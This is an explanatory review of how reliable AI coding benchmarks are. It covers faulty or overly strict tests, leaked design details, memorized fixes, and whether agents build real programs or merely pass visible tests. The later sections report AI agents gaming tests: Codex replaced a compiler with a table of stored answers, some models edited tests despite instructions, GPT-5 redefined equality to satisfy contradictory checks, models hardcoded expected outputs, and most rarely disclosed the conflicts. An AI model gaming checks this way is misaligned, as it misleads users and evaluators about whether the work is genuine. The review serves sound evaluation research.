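OpenAI found these examples in an audit published in February 2026. It ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified and audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced particular implementation details, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they were too wide because they checked for functionality not requested in the description, as in the sympy task. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

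These percentages don't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. But the audit found about 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified is faulty, even if the 362 tasks outside the audit are all sound. The best system at the time left about 95 tasks unsolved. With faults this common among the hardest tasks, the last few points on the benchmark are weak evidence of a model's ability.

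OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways:

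- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, studying the description, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

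OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30% of tasks being broken. Unlike the February figure, this estimate covers the whole public benchmark, but it would miss any broken task that the first filter did not flag.

However, OpenAI's count of "broken" tasks includes some whose tests check too little, along with those that have overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. Tests that check too little make scores too high, because incomplete answers can pass. They were the most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agents' review. Excluding those tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark has a main fault that could make a sensible answer fail.

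Models can still pass many of the broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the top system passed about 587 of them. Even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so that system must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have passed them because the tests were weak, or because it guessed or had memorized the missing detail.

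### Estimates for whole benchmarks

Expert reviews are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to automate the search for overly strict tests. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests. Each model judged whether the tests would accept every correct solution that competent developers might reasonably write if they knew the project but had seen neither the tests nor the original repair. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models answered no.

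They checked the method on tasks already assessed for strictness. It flagged 100 of the 112 tasks that human reviewers had identified as too strict, and only 4 of the 94 that seemed fine based on both human review and agents' results. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

In one flagged task, Django 16667, a form field for choosing a date crashed if someone submitted an enormous year. According to the issue, the fix only has to stop the crash, but the test also requires the field to return exactly `0-0-0`. A developer could reasonably have the field return the submitted values instead, as it already does for other invalid dates, but that solution would fail the test.

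The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap was more than 50 points at every level of difficulty.

A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed answers were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements and then regraded 2,186 failed answers. Of these, 61% passed. Counting the answers that passed as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions, or roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

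Those gains are probably too high. When Aggarwal and Hu made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed answers to those tasks passed. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong answers that passed because the new tests were weaker. The two models also judged each task without seeing the project's code, and that code can make an unstated choice fairly obvious, as with `violation_error_code` in Django. The method flagged four supposedly fine tasks whose tests did require one choice among several, but this strictness did little damage because nearly all the top submissions made the required choice and passed.

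### When memory replaces the missing detail

False failures may affect some models more than others, which would further distort comparisons between them. A model that saw the original repair during training may have learned the required name.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was Django 14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1, and decided to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behavior. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training, because they had the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests.

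In such a case, a model can remember the answer even though the evaluator has withheld the test. If two models were equally good at programming, the one that remembered Django's release notes would get the higher score. Showing both models the name would remove this advantage, but a model that remembered the whole repair would still have one.

### SWE-Bench Pro's remedy

SWE-Bench Pro tries to prevent false failures by telling the model what the hidden tests expect. Deng and colleagues give each task up to three pieces of text. A problem statement describes the bug or feature in the style of a GitHub issue. A list of requirements, written by people who could see the tests and the reference solution, adds details that the tests check, such as the exact wording of an error message. If the solution creates or changes public functions or classes, an interface section lists their names, inputs,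 outputs and file paths.

Deng and colleagues print in full one task from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. The task is to add Google Books as a backup source of book information. The problem statement explains why this would be useful and what should happen when a search returns no match or several matches.

Some of the added text supplies design details that nobody could be expected to guess. The new function must be called `stage_from_google_books`, and a list of approved sources must contain the exact string `google_books`. Other parts specify where to work, such as `scripts/affiliate_server.py`. Others describe behavior that a careful developer might have worked out, such as adding new identifiers to a record instead of replacing existing ones.

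Deng and colleagues say the requirements describe the expected behavior without prescribing how to implement it, but the requirements in their own example also include steps in the solution. The model must save the information with an existing function, `Batch.add_items`, and use `stage_bookworm_metadata` in place of some older code.

Deng and colleagues measured how much the added requirements and interface matter by running two models with and without them. The models could not see the grading tests in either case.

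| Model | Problem statement, requirements and interface | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost roughly two-thirds of their successes. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false failures. They argue that without the added text, agents produce a wider variety of solutions, especially for new features, while the tests accept only a narrow range. They also say that an agent should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone. If that is true, many of the lost answers may have been good solutions that didn't use the names the tests require.

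But the additions also made the tasks easier by specifying which files to open, which functions to write and which unusual cases to handle. Without this help, an agent might look in the wrong place or overlook a case, and its answer would then be wrong by any standard.

The limits on the runs make this second explanation more plausible. Each agent had at most 50 turns and $2 to spend per task, so an agent that lost time searching for the right file might not finish. Even with the full text, GPT-5 never submitted an answer in 73% of its failures under these limits. A run with no answer can't be a false failure, so if removing the requirements made more runs end this way, part of the drop reflects lost help. Deng and colleagues do not report how often agents submitted an answer with only the problem statement.

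The experiment therefore shows that the added text matters a great deal, but not how much of the loss comes from each of the two causes. Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the interface together, which took away the names, locations and behavior. They also report only how many tasks the agents solved, and both causes reduce that number. Separating the causes would require checking how many of the failed answers did what the problem statement asked, or grading them again with looser tests.

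*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), which studies such hints, comes closer to isolating the effect of the interface. It used 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose tests depend on names that the solution introduces. When agents received only the declarations (the names, types and inputs of the new functions, and the paths of any new files), GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 55.9% to 73.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 10.3% to 29.4%. These agents got no description of what the functions should do, so false failures probably explain some of the drop that Deng and colleagues measured.

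Even this comparison is confounded, because a declaration also hints at how to divide up the work. It is also noisy, because each model attempted each task only once. GPT-5.6 Luna scored no better with the names alone than with nothing, and adding descriptions to the full declarations brought its score back down to 57.4%. More information seems unlikely to hurt that much, so chance could explain a good part of the apparent gain.

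Adding text to the tasks has not eliminated false failures either. OpenAI's July audit and Aggarwal and Hu both examined SWE-Bench Pro tasks that included the added text, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged a larger share of tasks in Pro than in Verified. Pro's tasks require bigger code changes, so its tests have more details to check, and the people who wrote the requirements had more chances to leave one out.

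### Is ProgramBench impossible?

Some benchmarks avoid most of these problems by testing only what a finished program does. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a working program and its documentation, but no source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The agent can use any programming language and code structure. It has no internet access and never sees the tests.

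The tests run the new program and compare its output, exit codes and effects on files with those of the original. No test refers to the program's internal parts, so a function name like `get_annotation` can't cause a false failure here. The agent can't see the tests, but it can run the original to find out what it does with any input.

When the benchmark came out in May 2026, Yang and colleagues had tried nine models, and none had fully solved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Some readers wondered whether the tasks were possible.

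The forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* accepts that an agent can answer most questions by running the original program, but points out that the agent has to know which inputs to try. A program might behave normally except when given one secret word, which an agent would have no reason to try. The post's real example is seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. Its tests reportedly use two subcommands missing from the supplied documentation. One finds stretches of a repeated letter, and the other, `kfreq`, counts short sequences. The post adds that the AI agent that wrote the tests knew these subcommands were undocumented.

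Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that behavior would be almost impossible to discover if it didn't show up in the documentation, the help text or ordinary exploration. But they report auditing all 200 tasks and finding no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. They also looked for tests that might depend on incidental features of the original, such as how it rounds numbers. Output reflecting such features could plausibly appear in five tasks, but no test in those tasks checked it.

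The post and the audit disagree about seqtk. They may have used different standards, since a subcommand could be missing from the written documentation but listed in the program's help text. If neither lists `kfreq`, the audit missed a case, and being able to run the original program would help the agent little, because it would first have to guess the subcommand's name.

One mistake of this kind can make a task impossible to solve fully, because an agent must pass every test. The median task has 770 tests. Suppose that one test in 1,000 required something undiscoverable, and that such tests were scattered at random. A task with 770 tests would have about a 46% chance (0.999⁷⁷⁰) of containing none of them, so more than half of such tasks would be impossible to solve fully. The share of tests passed would barely change, but Yang and colleagues warn that this share does not reliably show how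 much of a program works.

Another concern, from a reader's comment on the post, is that about 10% of the tests in one task are labeled as failed by the original program and ignored by the grader. Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original does not pass consistently, so these are probably discarded tests and would not count against an agent.

About a week after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with John Yang, who also helped create SWE-bench. Yang said people had also doubted that models would ever resolve the real GitHub issues in SWE-bench. That is a fair reply to the broad complaint that the tasks are simply too hard, because SWE-bench scores have since risen so far. It does not address the complaint about seqtk, because a model could not learn that an undocumented subcommand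 exists by getting better at programming.

A score of zero is weak evidence on either side. Cuadron and Gupta found that, for one in five task descriptions in their benchmark, two models had failed all 16 attempts. They kept such tasks only after Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had looked for behavior that the hidden tests required but the descriptions omitted. In the main experiment, agents passed these tasks only 0.9 to 3.6 points less often than the tasks the two models had solved. By then, a later review had rewritten 22.7% of the benchmark's descriptions, which may have made some of these tasks solvable. For seqtk, a more direct check is to run the supplied program and see whether its help text lists the two subcommands.

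## Is the gain a leaked design or a clearer task?

When Li and colleagues showed agents the fail-to-pass tests, scores rose by about 44 points. Gains like this have two main explanations. The tests may leak the design, revealing choices the model could not have known because other choices were just as reasonable. Or they may make the task clearer, by spelling out requirements that a good engineer would have worked out from the issue and the code, or learned by asking.

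The two explanations lead to opposite readings of the score the model gets without seeing the tests. If the tests mostly leak the design, many of the answers that failed without them were wrongly marked as failures, and the score understates the model's ability. If the tests mostly clarify the task, those failures were genuine, because the model missed something it should have worked out and succeeded only when the tests gave it that information.

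### What a model could have known

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) uses Django 15869 as an example. The task is to phase out a template filter called `length_is` in favor of `length`. Any competent answer would make the old filter give a deprecation warning, but the test also checks the warning's exact wording, which isn't in the description. A model can copy the wording if it sees the test, but otherwise has almost no chance of matching it.

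Django 16642 concerns compressed files whose names end in `.Z`. The issue does not give the name that Python's `mimetypes.guess_type()` function returns for this type of compression. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model DeepSeek-V3.2 assumed the name was "Z" and wrote a faulty fix. A developer could have found the real name by calling the function once. A visible test would have exposed the mistake without revealing anything the model couldn't have found out itself.

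Aggarwal and Hu separate these cases with a four-point scale. A task scores 1 if its tests check only what is in the description, and 2 if they add only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of exception. Design leaks begin at 3, which means the tests accept just one of several valid results, such as an exact message. A task scores 4 if its tests depend on how the developers wrote the solution, for example by calling a new function that isn't named in the description.

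The scale is based on whether a reasonable alternative would fail the hidden tests, not on how likely a developer is to choose that alternative. The name `violation_error_code` in Django 16560 is therefore a design leak, although seeing it adds little to the score if most models would have picked it anyway.

Tests that the model can run also catch ordinary mistakes, a benefit that fits neither explanation. In *FeatureBench*, the most common error in Claude Opus 4.5's failed answers was a `NameError`, which Python raises when code uses an undefined name. The model also guessed how functions in other files worked instead of opening the files, which led to further errors. Running almost any test of the feature would expose such mistakes, however clear the task was.

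### A summary in place of the test code

Li and colleagues favor the clearer-task explanation. They argue that GitHub issues are often vague while the tests are strict, and that the tests help mainly because agents can learn from them exactly what the task requires. To check this, they had a language model summarize in prose the features the tests required, with no code or assertions, and gave agents the summary instead of the test code. The tests' contribution fell by only 4%.

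The paper doesn't specify whether the 4% figure means four percentage points or 4% of the gain, but at least nine-tenths of the gain remained either way. It concludes that the gain comes from clearer requirements, not from criteria that agents could never have inferred.

But the model wrote the summaries from the tests, so they may contain the same design details. A faithful summary of the Django 16560 tests would have to mention that constraints accept an argument called `violation_error_code`, which gives away the name without including any test code. A summary of the `length_is` test could quote the warning in full. The written requirements in SWE-Bench Pro, which also come from the tests, contain such details.

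The small drop is a reason to suspect that the summaries kept such details. Aggarwal and Hu flagged many tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro as having overly strict tests, and even the best submissions to Verified failed most of the flagged tasks. If the summaries had left out the details that these tests require, agents would probably have lost much more than 4%.

Another possibility is that the agents could still run the tests, as in the main experiment. If the summary replaced only the code in the prompt, an agent could have opened the test files or learned the required names from error messages. The prompt's list of test names would sometimes have been enough to reveal them, since a name like `test_repr_with_violation_error_code` contains the name of Django's new argument.

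If the agents could neither open nor run the tests, the result is more impressive, because they got most of the benefit without any feedback on their code. Li and colleagues do not state which setup they used, or give the benchmark, the model or the number of tasks. The control shows that agents don't need to read the test code, but it can't show whether the gain came from clearer requirements or from leaked names.

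### Tests by an agent that never saw the originals

Li and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment that kept the grading tests hidden throughout. A stronger model read the issue and the code and wrote its own tests, with instructions to cover all the unusual cases. A weaker model then tried to solve the task with those tests. The two models shared 120 steps, the same number the weaker model had when it worked alone. To save money, the researchers used 100 tasks from each dataset.

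| Benchmark | Wrote the tests | Wrote the solution | Gain over the second model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 26 points |
| SWE-bench Live | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | 24 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, Python | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | 28 points |
| SWE-bench Pro, Go | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | 19 points |

A model that has not seen the grading tests can match the design choices they require only by guessing, inferring or remembering those choices. Some models have memorized fixes from SWE-bench Verified, so memory could explain some of the gain there. But the gains were about as large on the two newer benchmarks, so memory is probably not the main cause. Most of the 19 to 28 points must come from information that a capable reader could find in the issue and the code.

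The gain depended on having a stronger model write the tests. When a weak model wrote its own tests, its score rose by at most 4%. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, where they asked four models to write either more or fewer tests of their own while working on SWE-bench Verified. The number of tasks each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Writing tests seems to add little to what a model already understands. The weaker models in Li and colleagues' experiment benefited because a stronger model had understood the task better.

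The stronger model may simply have been doing the hard part. Li and colleagues report that the pair of models did better than the stronger model alone, which would mean that the weaker one contributed something. That claim is unlikely to be true of SWE-bench Verified, because GPT-5 solves over 70% of those tasks alone, while GPT-4o solved at most 68% even with the real tests and one other kind of hint. The claim is more believable for the newer benchmarks, where the two models were closer in ability.

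Li and colleagues go further and claim that a strong enough agent can infer the criteria in the real tests. Their own assessment of the agent-written tests gives only weak support for this. GPT-5 compared these tests with the originals, and the researchers then checked its judgments by hand:

- 20.5% fully reproduced the issue.
- 55.5% missed some of the cases.
- 12.5% failed to reproduce the issue at all.
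- In the remaining 11.5%, the agent did not work out how to run the project.

In about four tasks out of five, the stronger model did not recover everything the real tests check. Some of what it missed could surely be inferred, such as an unusual input that a more careful engineer would have thought of. Some may have been an arbitrary name or message. The assessment doesn't distinguish between the two, so it can't show how much an even better model would recover.

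The agent-written tests also helped less than the real ones, with an average gain of about 24 points compared with about 44. We would expect a gap like this if the real tests leaked design details, but the comparison is too loose to prove that they did or to treat the 20-point difference as the value of the leak. The larger figure comes from all the tasks and a different mix of models, and with only 100 tasks, each agent-written gain could be off by roughly 10 points. The real tests were also more complete and more reliable, which would make them more useful even if they contained no arbitrary choices.

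Information recovered from the code can also help when it is written as prose. REAgent, an agent built by Kuang and colleagues, reads the issue, explores the project and writes a detailed specification covering the expected behavior, the likely cause, the code to change and how to check the result. It then writes tests from this specification, tries a solution and uses the results to revise the specification. The grading tests are not used until the end.

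With the same underlying model, REAgent solved 7 to 11 more tasks out of 100 than Trae-agent, the strongest existing system in the comparison. In the `.Z` task, REAgent's specification included the correct content type, which led to a correct fix. When Kuang and colleagues replaced REAgent's exploration of the code with a keyword search, its score fell by an average of 9.5 points, about the size of its lead over Trae-agent.

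REAgent's tests improved along with its specifications. Depending on the model and benchmark, 15% to 27% of the tests were correct after one round, and 27% to 43% were correct after three. The models could therefore find much of what their first attempts lacked by working through more rounds.

Not all of REAgent's lead comes from a clearer task, though. The comparison is between two whole systems, and many of Trae-agent's answers failed because the changes couldn't be applied to the code without an error. On SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek-V3.2, 61% of Trae-agent's changes could be applied, compared with 83% of REAgent's.

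### When all of TDFlow's own tests were valid

Han and colleagues also support the clearer-task explanation. TDFlow solved 94.3% of tasks with the developers' tests and 68.0% with tests it wrote itself. On the tasks where all of its own tests were valid, however, it solved 93.3%. The researchers conclude that it makes no fundamental difference whether a person or a model writes the tests, as long as the tests reproduce the problem.

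If so, the developers' tests gain no special advantage from the design details they contain. But the comparison has a selection effect, because Han and colleagues count a test as valid only if it fails on the original code and passes with the reference solution. Any test that assumes a different design from the developers' will fail on the reference solution and count as invalid.

Suppose TDFlow had written a test for the Django constraint task that used the name `error_code`. The test would reflect a sensible reading of the issue, but the reference solution would fail it because the developers chose `violation_error_code`. The task would then be excluded from the group with only valid tests. That group therefore contains only tasks where TDFlow's own tests matched the developers' design or did not depend on it, and a leak would help least on those tasks.

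They are probably easier in other ways too. A clear issue with an obvious correct result makes both valid tests and the solution easier to write. The 94.3% covers easy and hard tasks alike. A fair comparison would require TDFlow's score with the developers' tests on the same group of tasks, which Han and colleagues do not report.

Suppose half the tasks are clear and half are not, and that with the developers' tests TDFlow solves 99% of the clear ones and 90% of the others. Its overall score would be 94.5%, very close to the real figure. If it solved 93.3% of the clear tasks with its own tests, the two headline numbers would differ by only 1.2 points, even though the developers' tests would add nearly six points on the clear tasks.

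In this group, TDFlow worked from its own tests and still passed the hidden grading tests 93.3% of the time. That supports the narrower claim that on many tasks a model can satisfy the developers' tests without seeing them, as long as it has understood the problem. The group can't have been larger than about 73% of the benchmark, since 93.3% of anything larger would exceed TDFlow's total score of 68.0%. It was probably much smaller, because TDFlow also solved most of the tasks where only some of its tests were invalid.

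### How much of the gain can each explanation claim?

For weaker models, clearer requirements probably account for about half of the gain. Tests that agents wrote without seeing the originals added around 24 points, while the real tests added around 44. The estimate shares the weaknesses of that comparison, and it counts the benefit of running the tests as part of the clearer task. The other half combines unusual cases that the agents missed, more reliable feedback and design details, and none of the experiments separates these.

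For stronger systems, the regraded answers in Aggarwal and Hu's study give a rough upper limit on the effect of design details. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified failed about 127 tasks on average. After Claude loosened the strict tests, the median submission passed 45 more tasks. Arbitrary requirements may therefore explain about a third of the failures.

Their share of the hint gain would be larger, because a model that sees the tests fixes only some of its failures, and the answers with just a wrong name or message are the easiest to fix. If the model fixed 80% of its failures, including all 45 of these, design details would account for about 44% of the gain. TDFlow's reported scores imply a fix rate of about 80%. If the model fixed only half of its failures, again including all 45, the share would be about 71%.

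Both figures are probably too high, since some of the 45 answers passed only because the loosened tests were weaker. In a stricter version of the experiment, Claude could leave a test unchanged if it found nothing wrong with it, and was not told why the two judges had flagged the task. In that version, 49% of the failed answers to flagged tasks then passed, down from 61%.

Aggarwal and Hu's study also contains direct evidence for the clearer-task explanation. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, most of the answers that newly passed came from five tasks. They inspected a few of these answers for each task, and in four of the five, the answers fixed the case in the issue but missed a closely related one that the original test covered. These were real mistakes, and seeing the test would have shown the model a requirement that a careful engineer would have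 met anyway.

The estimates for weaker and stronger systems don't conflict. A weak model misses many requirements that it could have inferred, so seeing the tests clarifies a lot. As models improve, they miss fewer of these, and arbitrary details should make up more of what they still miss. The mix also depends on the benchmark. Leaked names can't explain much of the gain on FeatureBench, whose descriptions already include them. The SWE-Bench Pro experiment removed names and behavior together, so it can't separate their effects. A more direct test would give models the required behavior without the names, and separately the names without the behavior.

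Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now so high that neither a leaked design nor a clearer task could raise them much. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the best score had reached 97% by September 2026, which leaves about 15 tasks unsolved. Since OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks, the best system must have passed at least 67 of them. Many of these tasks leave out details, and the score can't show whether the system inferred, guessed or remembered them.

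## Do models build the program or only pass the tests they can see?

A model can use a visible test to work out the right program, but it can also do whatever makes the test pass. In the sympy task, for example, a special case for the test's exact input would pass just as a general repair would. It would raise the score even if the task description already gave every name and requirement, so this problem is separate from leaked design details. Researchers usually call the problem reward hacking, though they disagree about what the term covers.

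Because both answers get the same result on the visible tests, researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Two sets of tests for one program

Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to get that evidence from held-out tests. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole program from a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests. The reference programs range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, at about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel at about 110,000 lines.

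The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database that answers SQL queries, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows. A held-out test might join two tables, group the result and filter the groups in one query. An average task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. According to the specification, people will use the program's features in such combinations, so Zhao and colleagues argue that a sound program should pass both sets, as their reference programs do.

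They measure the gap by subtracting the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate. A program that passes every visible test and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 40 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones.

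Gaps tended to be larger on longer programs, although length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and no held-out test.

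Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of single-feature tests. The benchmark's design adds to this imbalance because short tasks average 53 visible tests and long ones 54, although the long programs are about nine times the size. Short programs therefore have one visible test per 100 lines and long ones have one per 840, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of thinner testing.

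Models that scored lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had larger gaps between their visible and held-out test scores. They did nearly as well as stronger models on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones. Even the strongest models had some gap, and giving agents more steps did not reliably close it. In several settings, the largest gaps grew with more steps.

### From a table of answers to features that don't combine

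In the most blatant case, the task was to write a C compiler. Codex worked out the correct outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table, where its "compiler" looked them up. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software around the agent discarded this version because the table scored higher on the visible tests. The selection rule is therefore partly responsible for the result, since it would have chosen the table even if the model rarely produced one.

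Zhao and colleagues found few such deliberate exploits. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. An agent can produce this kind of program by fixing one failing test after another, without any attempt to deceive.

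Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Their appendix includes a counterexample, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Its developers tested it on a public collection of C programs and never tuned it to SpecBench, so gaming the visible tests can't explain the 14.5-point gap.

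Nearly all of the compiler's failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected. Such programs make up 61 of the task's 299 held-out tests, while the visible tests check ordinary language features. An agent could build a compiler that handles every valid program but never rejects an invalid one, and its visible and held-out scores would differ by about 20 points. A small gap doesn't prove that a compiler is good, since one that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero.

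Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents were only aiming at the tests they could see, this should have closed the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Some of the gap evidently comes from programs that the agents could not get right even with better tests.

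### A perfect score without the requested library

Held-out tests also miss some failures, because they check what a program does and not whether it is what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for Angular, a web application framework. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. In 12 of the 18 runs, they could execute the 222 grading tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

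In the six runs without access to the tests, agents passed between 148 and 189 of them. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, agents passed 221 or 222. In the other run, the agent never ran the tests and passed 161.

The tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In 7 of the 12 runs, the agent had written some of the behavior directly into that page, and at least one of the library's four main parts was unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling pieces of the library. In one run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed afterward, whereas the same change broke 12 of them in a run where the page did use the library.

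Ma and colleagues say that the agents were not cheating, since the tests were accurate and the agents could not read them. The page behaved correctly, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. But anyone using the library in another application would have found parts of it missing or untested.

### Tests that no honest answer can pass

Another way to measure gaming is to use tests that can't be passed honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They made two versions of each task, one with a single expected result changed to contradict the description and one with an added check that contradicted an existing one. They told agents to follow the description over the tests, so an agent could pass only by disobeying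 its instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered expected result and 54% of those with contradictory checks. On the contest problems with one altered expected result, it passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite an instruction not to, while others left the tests alone and wrote code that recognized them. In a task about Django's `violation_error_code`, the altered test required the error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 passed by redefining what counted as equal.

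The agents in these runs could both read and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero. That drop was almost guaranteed, since a model can't aim at a wrong answer it has never seen. But agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented editing, which helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1 that gamed mainly by changing the tests. It did not stop agents from writing special cases.

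The average rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks got slightly worse, rising from 33% to 38%, when agents could submit several times and see which tests failed. Letting agents stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

Models differ greatly in how often they game tests. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 model versions 20 simple functions to write, such as a check for leap years. Each function came with five visible tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Every version attempted each task three times, under different amounts of pressure to succeed. The models gamed the false test in 64% of attempts. Later versions generally gamed it less, with large drops from one version to the next in several model families, but one family had high rates in every version.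 The rate depended far more on the model than on the task or the pressure.

The prompt in that experiment said that the user would accept the work only if all the tests passed. A model might reasonably have concluded that the user wanted the odd result, but it should then have mentioned the conflict. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a related study, reports that models clearly explained the conflict in only 72 of 264 gamed attempts (27%).

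### Held-out tests or a judge?

On ordinary tasks, which a model can solve honestly, an evaluator has to detect gaming after the fact. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of doing this on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. They withheld up to ten tests per problem and left the rest in a folder where agents could read, run or edit them. They also had a language model read each problem and the submitted code and judge whether the solution was legitimate.

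The held-out tests misclassified submissions in both directions. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test, visible and held-out, without solving the general problem.

On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 as a judge flagged one honest solution as gaming and missed no known case of gaming. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added very little to a good judge. Their evidence is limited because they compared judges on only 12 confirmed cases and did not check every unflagged solution by hand.

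The result also depends on how Gabor and colleagues chose the held-out tests. They drew these at random from the same set as the visible ones, so a shortcut that passed one group often passed the other. For example, a program might solve small inputs properly, print 0 for all large ones, and pass because 0 is usually right. SpecBench's held-out tests deliberately differ from its visible ones, which makes them better at exposing weak programs but also more likely to catch honest mistakes.

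Model judges miss more gaming in larger projects. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for gaming, and the models caught 86% to 89% of cases on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. One judge accepted an agent's excuse that it was preserving compatibility with older code, even though the task was to stop preferring the old option.

Gaming was rare on EvilGenie's 145 clear problems. Codex with GPT-5 hardcoded expected answers on one of them, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so on three. On the nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the description, Codex hardcoded answers on four and Claude Code on three. One of these nine problems asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the tests accept only (20250126, 1). Copying that pair is practically the only way to pass. When tests are this strict, a model that copies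 an expected answer can be both gaming the test and learning a design detail from it.

### Seven cases in 800 runs

Two of the studies that measured hint gains on SWE-bench looked for gaming and found almost none. Han and colleagues had three programmers check TDFlow's results for gaming on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 300 from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of the original benchmark. Han and colleagues counted a result as a failure if at least two of the programmers agreed that TDFlow had gamed the tests, which happened in seven cases. That is about 1% of the tasks, even excluding the 67 that TDFlow could not run.

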